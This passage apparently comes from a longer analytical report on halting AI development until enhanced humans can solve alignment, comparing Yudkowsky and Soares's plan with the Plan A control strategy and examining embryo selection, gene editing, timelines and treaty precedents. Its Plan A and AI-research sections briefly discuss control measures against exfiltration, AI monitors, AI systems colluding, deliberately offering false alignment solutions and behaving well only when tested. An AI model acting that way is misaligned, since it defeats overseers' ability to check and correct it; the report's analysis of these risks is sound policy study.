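| Danger goes 3 times as fast, protection 1.5 times | 6.7 years | 20 years | Danger |

As Bostrom said, speeding up everything equally doesn't change whether the danger or the protection comes first. The third case reflects his view that AI development involves a lot of experiment while alignment is mostly theory. The fourth reflects Benson-Tilsen's worry that Blue research will outpace regulation. With these starting dates, protection comes first only if enhancement speeds up protection more than 1.5 times (30 ÷ 20) as much as it speeds up the danger.

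The required advantage grows if the enhanced people arrive later. If they arrive after 10 years at the old pace, danger is 10 years away and protection is 20, so the ratio has to be more than 2. On Bostrom's figures, danger and protection would arrive at the same time. If they arrive after 15 years, the ratio has to be more than 3 (15 ÷ 5). And if AI developers expect the enhanced people and work 1.5 times as fast from the start, they finish in 13.3 years, so enhanced people who arrive in year 15 are too late.

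A ban on dangerous research changes the result even without enhancement. If work on protection continues at today's pace, it catches up after 10 years and is complete after 30. Enhancement could shorten the ban, but people would need to wait for it only if unenhanced researchers could never solve the problem or could not tell whether they had solved it. The case for keeping a ban until people are enhanced therefore depends more on whether Dai is right that some problems are beyond unenhanced people than on how much enhancement speeds up research.

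## Halting AI and then enhancing people: the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky once argued that waiting for human enhancement could be fatal. He and Nate Soares, with whom he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), now hold a position close to Dai's. They think humanity should stop trying to build superintelligence, make some people much more intelligent, and leave alignment to those people. Their plan is the fullest current version of conditional relinquishment, though their organisation originally aimed to build superintelligence.

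### From building AI to stopping it

In 2000, Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It tried several lines of research over the next two decades. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the latest, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

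In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that six months was far too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs (the computations that produce new AI models), with no exceptions for governments or armies. He might have allowed AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but he would have dropped this exception at once if it complicated the ban.

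In 2024 the institute explained its new strategy, which put policy and public communication ahead of research and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The institute thought this strategy was very unlikely to work, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

The strategy also addressed how a halt might end. Regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to continue, so Soares suggested that researchers give up building AI from scratch and work instead on enhancing people or on whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). He thought this work would be much less risky and that its success would be easier to judge. Others at the institute differed in how hopeful they were about this idea.

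Soares was right that officials can measure a rise in intelligence more easily than the safety of an AI. But they would learn only that the researchers had become more capable, and would still have to decide whether to believe them when they announced that they had solved alignment.

The 2025 book mainly argues for the halt, and most of the case for enhancement is on its website, which favours biotechnology over brain emulation. The institute's draft treaty, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does not depend on either technology. Its restrictions would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, so a government could sign it without endorsing enhancement.

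### The alchemists' problem

Yudkowsky and Soares do not trust today's researchers to recognise a real solution to alignment, just as alchemists could not have recognised the secret of making gold. Modern scientists also cling to favourite theories, sometimes until they die. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this is usually tolerable because one alchemist's mistake does not wipe out humanity, but a mistake about superintelligence might.

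Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 100 proposed solutions to alignment would work, and that researchers accept 90 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Only about 4 per cent of the proposals they accept would then work (0.009 ÷ 0.207). To raise that figure to 90 per cent, they would have to cut the share of bad proposals they accept from one in five to about one in 1,000, a 200-fold reduction, without rejecting more of the good ones.

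Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhancement could produce people like that. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could observe satellite clocks running at different speeds from clocks on the ground. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on the book's website, they describe researchers so able that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it actually would. Such people would not have accepted Aristotle's physics even if everyone around them had. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident.

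Meeting this standard takes judgement more than intelligence, and great scientists sometimes fail to meet it. Einstein spent much of his last 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. If people one or two steps beyond him were better at inventing theories but no better at doubting them, they could produce more convincing false solutions.

But this kind of judgement is fairly easy to test. Governments could ask enhanced researchers to predict the results of experiments and the cost of projects, then compare how confident they were with how often they were right. A good record would be better evidence of their judgement than an IQ score, and a more sensible condition for ending a ban, though it would not prove that they were right about superintelligence, where nobody can run a trial first.

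### Why the halt comes first and why it would end

Enhancement would come far too late to protect anyone from an AI built in the next few years. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be true even if AI helped medical researchers enhance people sooner, because the enhanced people would still need time to solve alignment. So the first step of their plan is to shut down the companies developing the most advanced AI.

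They also think a ban could not last forever. Eventually, researchers would probably find cheaper ways to build powerful AI, or somebody would evade the controls. Studying existing AI systems might not help, because scientists would probably learn how to build more efficient ones long before they learned how to align them. Keeping humanity permanently at its present level would probably require draconian control of what people think and do.

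Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban. They hope that humanity's descendants will settle other planets and become whatever they wish to be. They expect biotechnology to keep advancing during a long ban, so societies would have to deal with much more intelligent people whether or not anyone had planned for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not experts in biotechnology, but researchers they have spoken to see promising approaches to enhancement. They call it the most promising of several possible paths and recommend investing in others too. They are more confident about the halt, which they would want even if enhancement turned out to be impossible. The ban would then have no known way to end, unless it failed or someone made an unforeseen discovery.

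### Could enhanced people be trusted?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI can learn to sound human while having very different motives. The institute's founders had wrongly assumed that intelligence would create good motives, but the new plan requires only that enhancement leave existing motives intact.

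This is more plausible for small enhancements than for large ones. One critic argued that anyone afraid of machines smarter than people should also be afraid of people with IQs above 300 and an ordinary desire for status. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the researchers would need only enough ability to design an aligned and stable superintelligence, and would not have to become superintelligent themselves. But nobody knows how much ability that takes, so the plan might require a larger enhancement than they can vouch for.

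Human motives also include ambition. A team that controlled the first superintelligence could take over the world, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people are right to worry about this. They expect the problem to be manageable if the researchers are already visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. They concede that this might not be easy, but think it more feasible than aligning a machine with an incomprehensible mind.

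The first safeguard works only for adults. A government could check an adult's record of generosity before offering treatment, but an embryo has no record. If enhancement is possible only before birth, the selectors would have to wait until the children had grown up to choose among them. By then the children who were ambitious but not altruistic would also be highly intelligent, and other employers or governments could recruit them. Clever candidates could also fake altruism if they knew what they stood to gain.

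The plan therefore depends heavily on the institution. It could divide authority among several teams and countries, so that no group could launch a superintelligence alone. This would not prevent a conspiracy, but governments have more experience restraining ambitious people than restraining machines.

### The charge of eugenics

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of wanting to save humanity only so that posthumans can replace it. It quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that people do not face this choice. The article also quotes him questioning whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children if "transhuman" children were possible.

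These remarks are a good reason to keep Yudkowsky's hopes for the distant future separate from any treaty. They do not show that the halt is a mistake, and Truthdig supports a permanent one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose to tell anyone whether to have children. They say supporters of the halt can argue later about whether governments should ban or subsidise enhancement.

The charge is stronger against the idea of producing children for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", and accept that creating one would raise ethical issues. If the members began as selected or edited embryos, they would grow up knowing that the world expected them to solve alignment. They would have to be free to choose other careers, so a programme would need many more children than the number of researchers it wanted. As Russell warned a century ago, the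 officials who ran it might not share the ideals of the people who designed it.

Truthdig prefers a permanent ban because it sees no reason to think that anyone could control a superintelligence. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares lasting control of a machine that rewrites itself to perpetual motion. Known physical laws rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a similar law against controlling such a machine, which weakens the comparison. If Yampolskiy is right, enhanced researchers might be the first to prove it. The ban would then have to become permanent, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a permanent ban could hold.

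Another worry is that a small team would decide the future for everyone. Even a perfect solution to alignment leaves open whose wishes the machine should follow. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "a thorny question" on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reply that people need to halt development whatever the answer is. That is a fair defence of the halt, but the second half of the plan gives the decision to enhanced people whose reasoning most others could not follow. Before the team finished its work, governments would therefore have to settle who chooses the machine's values.

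### If disaster is not nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares appear to put the chance of disaster above 95 per cent if AI development continues as it is. Many other people who work on AI safety put it between 5 and 30 per cent. Some commentators reject the premise. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be close to omnipotent and those, like him, who don't.

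Someone who puts the risk of AI killing everyone at 10 per cent might still find that appalling enough to want a halt, but they have much less reason to make it last until people are enhanced. Suppose a few years of ordinary safety research would halve the risk to 5 per cent. Waiting for enhancement could then remove at most another 5 percentage points. If the risk started at 95 per cent and ordinary research only lowered it to 90, enhancement could remove up to 90 points. The value of waiting for enhancement therefore depends on how far unenhanced people can reduce the risk, and on the harm done by the delay, which Bostrom's 2026 model estimates.

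### Letting AI do the research

Most AI companies hope that machines will help with alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes an early version of their plan, which was to push existing training methods as far as they will go, use smarter AI systems to help people supervise others, and have roughly aligned systems do safety research when time gets short. The essay argues that very little was being done on alignment, but describes this as probably the closest thing to a plausible plan.

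*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against two versions of the idea that AI could help solve alignment. According to *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review, the weak version uses AI only to help people understand what is going on inside other AI systems. The book accepts that fairly unintelligent systems could do this, but argues that understanding AI systems is not a plan for aligning them, just as learning what happens inside atoms is not a plan for building a reactor that doesn't melt down. In the strong version, AI does all the alignment work. The book replies that an AI able to do this would have to surpass human geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before alignment is solved.

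The argument assumes that the AI has to solve the whole problem at once. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* divides the problem into two steps. People would first build AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best humans alive, then direct those agents to work out how to align far more powerful systems. The agents would do the work that Yudkowsky and Soares assign to enhanced people. The agents would be available much sooner, and companies could make millions of copies of them. But they would not start out with human motives, so the first step already requires a good deal of alignment.

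AI's research record in 2026 is evidence against the simplest form of the book's claim. AI systems have solved famous problems that the best mathematicians could not, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. People have therefore had help from machines that surpass human experts in some fields, and have not lost control of the world.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check many proofs line by line, so mathematicians need not trust the system that produced them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that alignment has no equivalent check. Developers cannot train an AI on examples of correct solutions, because nobody has any, and they cannot safely test a proposal on a real superintelligence. An AI might produce a persuasive but false solution, by mistake or on purpose, leaving its readers in the same position as the alchemists.

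The same difficulty applies to enhanced humans, although less severely. Governments could not check the solution either, and would have to rely on the enhanced researchers' honesty and record of good judgement. People have long experience of judging honesty in one another but much less of judging it in AI, and an AI may behave well because it detects that someone is testing it.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published the most detailed alternative, *AI 2040*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors share much of Yudkowsky's fear of a race. *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

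In the story, the two governments first stop new training runs and declare where their AI chips are. After long negotiations, they let companies resume training under a shared limit on how capable AI may become. Companies have to publish their methods but not the finished models, which terrorists or secret projects could misuse. The governments raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment over the following years, along with disease and other problems.

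Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the plan's safety rests mainly on control, which means preventing these AI systems from doing harm even if they want to. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people, while teams of humans and machines kept trying to break the defences. These measures could not contain a true superintelligence, so nobody would build one yet.

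Researchers would also create some misaligned systems on purpose, under strict control, to see what they do. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can check alignment work, because researchers who have given a system a hidden goal can test whether their methods detect it. They still could not be sure the methods would work on a far more intelligent machine. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems capable enough to matter would probably collude with each other. Training the systems separately would make collusion harder, but companies train their systems in similar ways on similar text.

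Alexander expects the controlled systems to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. A thousand enhanced people working for 30 years would do 30,000, about a millionth as much. This gives Plan A an enormous advantage if alignment is like rocketry and needs a great deal of skilled labour. But if alignment needs a few people who can tell a true solution from a false one, the extra labour may only produce more false solutions. In the earlier example, 4 per cent of the accepted proposals would work whether the researchers considered 100 proposals or a million.

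Soares makes a similar objection in a response that Mowshowitz quotes. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks an honest AI would probably tell them to back off, and that they would probably continue anyway. His main hope is that the attempt would produce enough alarming evidence for world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

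The AI Futures Project calls that option Plan S and takes it seriously. *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the scenario, quotes the project's advice to prefer a shutdown if the agreement would be stable and if more capable AI would either not help much with safety or be too dangerous. The project's forecasters lean against a shutdown because they think even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and a race that resumed during a crisis would be worse than careful progress now.

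But Plan A has its own stability problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that companies and countries would accumulate computing power and knowledge of forbidden software techniques throughout the 2030s. A project that secretly used both might have superintelligence within a week. Fear of this could tempt others to cheat first, and if the agreement broke down, the race would resume faster than before. If a shutdown also stopped the building of data centres, there would be much less computing power available for such a race.

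Kokotajlo is not confident of success either. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him. Under Plan A, however, the date could move. Alexander writes that once aligned human-level systems controlled the most dangerous weapons, they could take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if necessary.

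The forecasters' account of a shutdown in *AI 2040* does not include human enhancement. When a reader asked why, one of the AI Futures Project authors replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared, and that better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors might help as much. The author added that enhanced children might grow up to race towards superintelligence, and faster than anyone today. The author also admitted being somewhat reluctant to raise a subject that makes people angry.

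The reader thought this missed the point of stopping. Plan A had asked what humanity would do with the extra time, and the reader answered that it should enhance people, much as a drunk or tired person should wait before making an irreversible decision. The reader argued that if everyone's IQ were 45 points higher, people would probably have options that nobody can imagine now. The author agreed that this would be a much bigger change than a few gifted children, but thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60.

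## How much enhancement biology could deliver, and how soon

Enhancing only embryos could not raise everyone's IQ by 45 points within 30 years, because most people who will be alive in 2056 have already been born. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs much less, since a few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough. How long the ban would have to last depends on how much biologists can raise intelligence and whether they can do it in adults or only before birth.

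### Enhancing adults

A treatment for adults would shorten the ban by about a generation. Benson-Tilsen reviewed the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and found most of them disappointing, dismissing drugs, brain training and better sleep as "weaksauce". If a simple chemical change made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. This argument doesn't rule out every method, because evolution could not use metal wires, and people today can easily get enough food to fuel a brain that burns more energy.

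Current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Programmers also don't know what signals a computer should send to help someone think. Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, than in connecting a brain to a computer.

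Benson-Tilsen disagrees with Soares that whole-brain emulation would be safer than building AI from scratch. Scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second, but know little about the slower processes that thinking also depends on. Engineers might fill the gaps by trial and error and end up with a mind whose values are distorted. A partial success could also give AI developers a major advance, so a ban on AI might have to cover emulation too.

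Gene editing in adult brains looks more promising in theory. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would count as strong cognitive enhancement. The patients could be experienced alignment researchers whose character is already known. But doctors would have to get the editing molecules into a large share of the brain's cells, and the molecules damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes have also had their effect by adulthood. Benson-Tilsen expects changes made before birth to succeed first.

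### What choosing embryos can add

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Researchers estimate the effects of these variants by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

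The expected gain, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is:

expected gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. E(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. For ten draws it is 1.54.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates the gain from choosing embryos with an ideal genetic score, one that captures all additive genetic variation (the effects that simply add together). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, it puts the standard deviation among siblings at 7.5 IQ points, near the bottom of the usual range of 7 to 11. The best of ten embryos would then gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

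Real polygenic scores capture less. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from embryo selection with the scores of the time. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a much better score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings, so that differences between families could not explain the results. Within a family, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a reasoning test. That test has only 13 questions and measures ability imprecisely. Correcting for this and including American siblings raised the estimate to about 0.45.

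Siblings share much of their DNA, so their scores vary about 0.71 (1/√2) times as much as those of the whole population. That makes s about 4.8 points (0.45 × 0.71 × 15), and the best of ten embryos gains about 7.4 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with an ideal score (s = 7.5) | Gain with the 2026 score (s = 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.4 points |
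| 100 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.6 points |

A gain of 30 points would take about 20,000 embryos with an ideal score and about 3 billion with the 2026 score. Better scores and more eggs would help, but simple selection can't produce strong cognitive enhancement.

Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree less about the size of the gain than their tone suggests. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* assumes that the best possible polygenic score would explain 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, so selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 points. That is less than the 8 points by which a person's scores differ on average when they take a test twice, a month apart. Without the correction for the short test, the 2026 score explains about 13 per cent (0.355²) and gives a gain of 5.8 points. The correction is reasonable,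 because parents care about ability rather than performance on 13 questions. But the researchers' company sells a product based on the score and keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't check the reported accuracy directly.

Most couples would gain less than these figures. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) puts the typical number of embryos at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *How to Make Superbabies* describes a service from the company Heliospect that was expected to add 3 to 7 points, which fits the calculation. All these gains are averages, and a chosen child could still be less intelligent than an unchosen sibling would have been.

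### Several generations in a dish

Larger gains would require selection over several generations. Shulman first described a fast way to do this in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would repeat the cycle until the genetic changes were large enough, and only then start a pregnancy.

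Shulman and Bostrom imagined that the new eggs and sperm could mature within six months. If every round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35 in two and a half years. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection gradually uses up the variation and the score may become less accurate in such unusual genomes.

Nobody can yet complete the cycle with human cells. In 2016 scientists managed the egg half in mice, turning stem cells into eggs that produced apparently healthy, fertile offspring. In July 2026 the company Conception announced that it had made early human eggs from stem cells, starting with a blood sample (Langtree, 2026, *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*). But the company says it still has to grow them to maturity (statement reproduced in Human Progress, *The first early human eggs from stem cells*).

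That missing stage is probably the hardest. According to Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, it is when an egg is thought to acquire imprints, chemical marks on its DNA that control which genes are active in the embryo. Sperm carry a different set, and a healthy baby needs both. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep transferred DNA from 277 adult udder cells into eggs and got one live lamb. Benson-Tilsen also worries that an embryo with almost the right marks could survive to birth as a sick baby.

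*The need for new reproductive technologies is severe and pressing* (2026) likewise identifies the poor quality of laboratory-made eggs and embryos as the major obstacle to their clinical use. Another team has made human eggs by placing DNA from skin cells in donated eggs, but the chromosomes do not yet divide properly. A member of that team told Saey (*Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells*) that clinical trials were at least a decade away. Iterated selection would require this process to work several times in a row.

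It would also make children less closely related to the couples who raised them and more closely related to each other, because scientists would probably need many donors to avoid inbreeding. Branwen guesses that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Many families could share that cost once the embryos existed.

Cloning, which Dai suggested as a way to get more people like von Neumann, would avoid the repeated rounds. Branwen estimates an immediate gain of three to four standard deviations from copying the best available donor. A clone can't have better genes than the donor, though, and would probably be less exceptional, because the donor's upbringing and luck also mattered. Cloners would face the same problem with imprints.

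### Editing hundreds of genes

Gene editing could add helpful variants that neither parent has. But according to Benson-Tilsen, nearly every variant linked to IQ changes it by less than half a point, so a gain of 30 points would take at least 60 successful edits, and probably hundreds.

In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher, Gyngell, Savulescu and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants may become technically possible in about 30 years. They modelled diseases rather than intelligence and predicted large effects. In their model, ten edits would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent.

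Their model assumes that scientists know which variants cause the disease. Usually they know only that a variant lies near the one responsible. This hardly matters for selection, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but in editing, changing the wrong letter achieves nothing or does harm. Editing tools also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and each additional edit increases that risk.

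Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful and thinks several strong methods could plausibly work within two decades. He thinks the main difficulty is again getting the chemical marks right, and that making a cell with the desired genome is probably easier. He is not a biologist and warns readers about his own "layman's optimism", which is a good reason to treat two decades as the early end of the range.

### Aiming for an IQ of 205

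Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average, which corresponds to an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion scores that high, so there is only about a 1 per cent chance that a world of 8 billion people contains one. He chose this level because he believes safe AI requires solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He doesn't want to go further because every additional change to human development adds risk.

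This explains why he wants a very large increase, but not why it should be seven standard deviations rather than five or nine. Nobody knows how hard the problems are. An IQ of 205 is also hard to interpret, because test designers calibrate their tests on ordinary people and could never find enough people at that level to compare.

His own figures fall short of the target. He calculates that raising an embryo's polygenic score by ten standard deviations would add at least 50 IQ points. The gain in IQ is smaller than the gain in score because the score captures only part of what makes people intelligent. At that rate, average parents would have a child with an IQ of about 150. An IQ of 205 is seven standard deviations above average. If each standard deviation of score adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, reaching 205 would take an increase of about 21 standard deviations in the score,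 or about 16 with the 2026 score's figure of 0.45. Starting with very intelligent donors would reduce the increase needed.

The highest-scoring person alive is probably a little over six standard deviations above average. An embryo at 16 standard deviations would have a combination of genes far outside anything researchers have observed. Predictions from polygenic scores depend on the effects of variants continuing to add up. Those effects may add up over the ordinary range but not beyond it, or the variants may start to cause illness. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo with a very large change in one trait might not survive. Benson-Tilsen agrees that pushing IQ too high would cause severe physical problems, but nobody knows where that limit is.

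A smaller target would avoid much of this uncertainty. An increase of 30 IQ points would leave the children of gifted parents within or near the known human range, and there could be thousands of them. That might be enough if alignment, like rocketry, can be solved by many very intelligent people. If it needs minds unlike any that have existed, biologists would have to attempt an increase well beyond the human range, which is the hardest kind to test.

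### When the researchers would be ready

The table below allows a year from a working technique to the first births, 20 to 25 years for the children to become researchers, and 10 to 20 years for their work. The 10 to 20 years is a guess, though Yudkowsky and Soares also allow years or decades for that work.

| Technique | Ready for use | Children become researchers | Their work is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
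| Simple embryo selection, gaining about 7 points | 2026 | 2047–2052 | 2057–2072 |
| Strong enhancement, if progress is very fast | 2035 | 2056–2061 | 2066–2081 |
| Strong enhancement within Benson-Tilsen's two decades | 2045 | 2066–2071 | 2076–2091 |
| Editing many genes, on the estimate of Visscher and colleagues | 2055 | 2076–2081 | 2086–2101 |

A ban that started now and waited for strong enhancement before birth would therefore have to last 40 to 75 years. Doctors might reasonably want to see the first few children reach ten before creating thousands more, which would add another decade to the ban.

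Superintelligence could arrive much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it would come in 2030 without an agreement to slow down. Leaders of AI companies tend to talk about years rather than decades. Even if superintelligence came in 2050, none of the strongly enhanced children in the table would have started work. The ten-year delay in Plan A would be long enough only for a treatment that worked in adults.

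Benson-Tilsen answers that people probably do have time, and that delaying AI only helps if they have some way out of the danger. Supporters of this research add that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if AI is 40 or 50 years away. That is a good reason to fund the research now, since it costs little compared with the stakes and would be useful if AI progress stalled, but not to rely on enhancement without a ban.

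AI could speed up the biology by helping scientists interpret genomes and design experiments, but it couldn't shorten childhood, which is about half the wait in the fastest case. A ban would take away some of this help unless it made an exception for AI in biology, which Yudkowsky once considered.

### Restraints on the enhancers

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of Lulu and Nana, two babies whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. Visscher and colleagues say he broke national regulations and the rules of informed consent. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and he went to prison.

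In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on creating children from edited eggs, sperm or embryos. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, the main editing tool. They suggested that the moratorium last about five years at first and exempt laboratory research that didn't lead to a pregnancy. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

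A moratorium on heritable editing until 2035 would hardly delay the enhancement of intelligence, because the techniques won't be ready before then. A permanent ban, however, would block one of the main ways to produce the enhanced minds that would allow a ban on AI to end. The reasons for banning heritable editing and AI are similar, since a mistake in either field could affect people who never agreed to the risk, although an editing error would at first harm only the edited children.

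Saey reports that the United States prohibits the genetic modification of human embryos, so clinical trials of laboratory-made eggs would probably take place elsewhere. But choosing between embryos is almost unregulated in the United States, where at least two companies, Nucleus and Herasight, already offer to test embryos for intelligence. According to *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026), Britain, Germany and France have banned selection by polygenic score, though loopholes remain.

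Investors are also funding embryo editing. In 2025 a new company called Preventive, backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out to develop it to prevent inherited disease. Techniques for preventing disease could later be used for enhancement, so companies might develop much of what the proposal needs even if no government funds a programme to produce geniuses.

### Side effects and unequal access

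Genes usually affect several traits, so selecting for intelligence could raise the risk of illness. The evidence so far is mostly reassuring for small changes. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that children with higher polygenic scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and psychosis, and did not show more signs of autism. These children had ordinary genomes, though, so the results are little evidence about an embryo 16 standard deviations above the mean.

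Parents could use some of the selection to protect health. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a method that moves a genome five standard deviations in total. Used entirely on IQ, it would add 30 points. If parents gave up 6 of those points, they could also improve three health traits by about half a standard deviation each. That seems worthwhile, but it protects only against the dangers scientists have learned to predict.

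Doctors remain cautious even about simple embryo selection. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which looked at breast cancer scores, advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic screening alone. The screening's long-term effects on children's health are still unknown.

Cost is the other common objection. Martschenko and Trejo point out that one cycle of IVF in the United States costs tens of thousands of dollars and that testing adds thousands more. They fear that social inequality will become biological. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the data come from them. The 2026 score's effect was 66 per cent as large in African American children and 59 per cent as large in East Asian American children. At those rates, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.4 points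 to 4.9 and 4.4 points respectively.

Benson-Tilsen replies that stronger methods would eventually make enhancement cheaper, because clinics could get the same gain with less work. Governments could also pay for it, as some already pay for IVF. Neither reply solves the problem of ancestry; that requires data from many more people around the world. Unequal access would not stop a few thousand enhanced researchers from working on alignment. But it could make the project look like a privilege for rich countries, and other countries might then refuse to keep a ban whose end depended on enhancement.

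Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that enhancement could be bad even for the people who get it. If the technology improves as fast as consumer electronics, someone enhanced as an embryo will be less capable than people born a few years later, because they can't replace their genes with a newer version. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race". People now have perhaps 20 or 30 years at their peak relative to others. They would instead have two or three, in their early twenties, and spend the rest of their lives falling behind. It might then be rational to want some enhancements banned for everyone.

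Sparrow accepts that the argument fails if progress is slow. By the estimates above, the gain from choosing among embryos rose from about 2.5 points in 2019 to 7.4 in 2026, or 0.7 points a year. At that pace, children born ten years apart would differ by 7 points on average, much less than classmates already differ from one another. A sudden move to iterated selection could produce a gap of 30 points or more within a few years, which would make his worry realistic.

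The argument also applies mainly to advantages that depend on being ahead of others, such as winning a job. A cure for cancer or a solution to alignment is just as valuable even if a cleverer person could have found it later. But rapid progress in enhancement could tempt governments to postpone the end of a ban. Whenever one group of enhanced researchers was ready, a more capable group would be growing up, so waiting another ten years would always look safer.

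## Whether a ban can hold for decades: biological weapons, recombinant DNA and AI

A ban on AI would have to hold for 40 to 75 years to last until strongly enhanced people had finished their work. Some treaties have lasted that long. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for 51 years, and almost every country has joined it. But the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, secretly violated it until the early 1990s. Scientists' best-known voluntary pause, on recombinant DNA experiments, lasted about seven months.

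### A weapon few armies wanted

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and do only defensive research. The country had been developing these weapons since the Second World War, and it destroyed its stocks without waiting for others to do the same. Advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the United States would lose little by giving them up. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly have helped countries without nuclear weapons.

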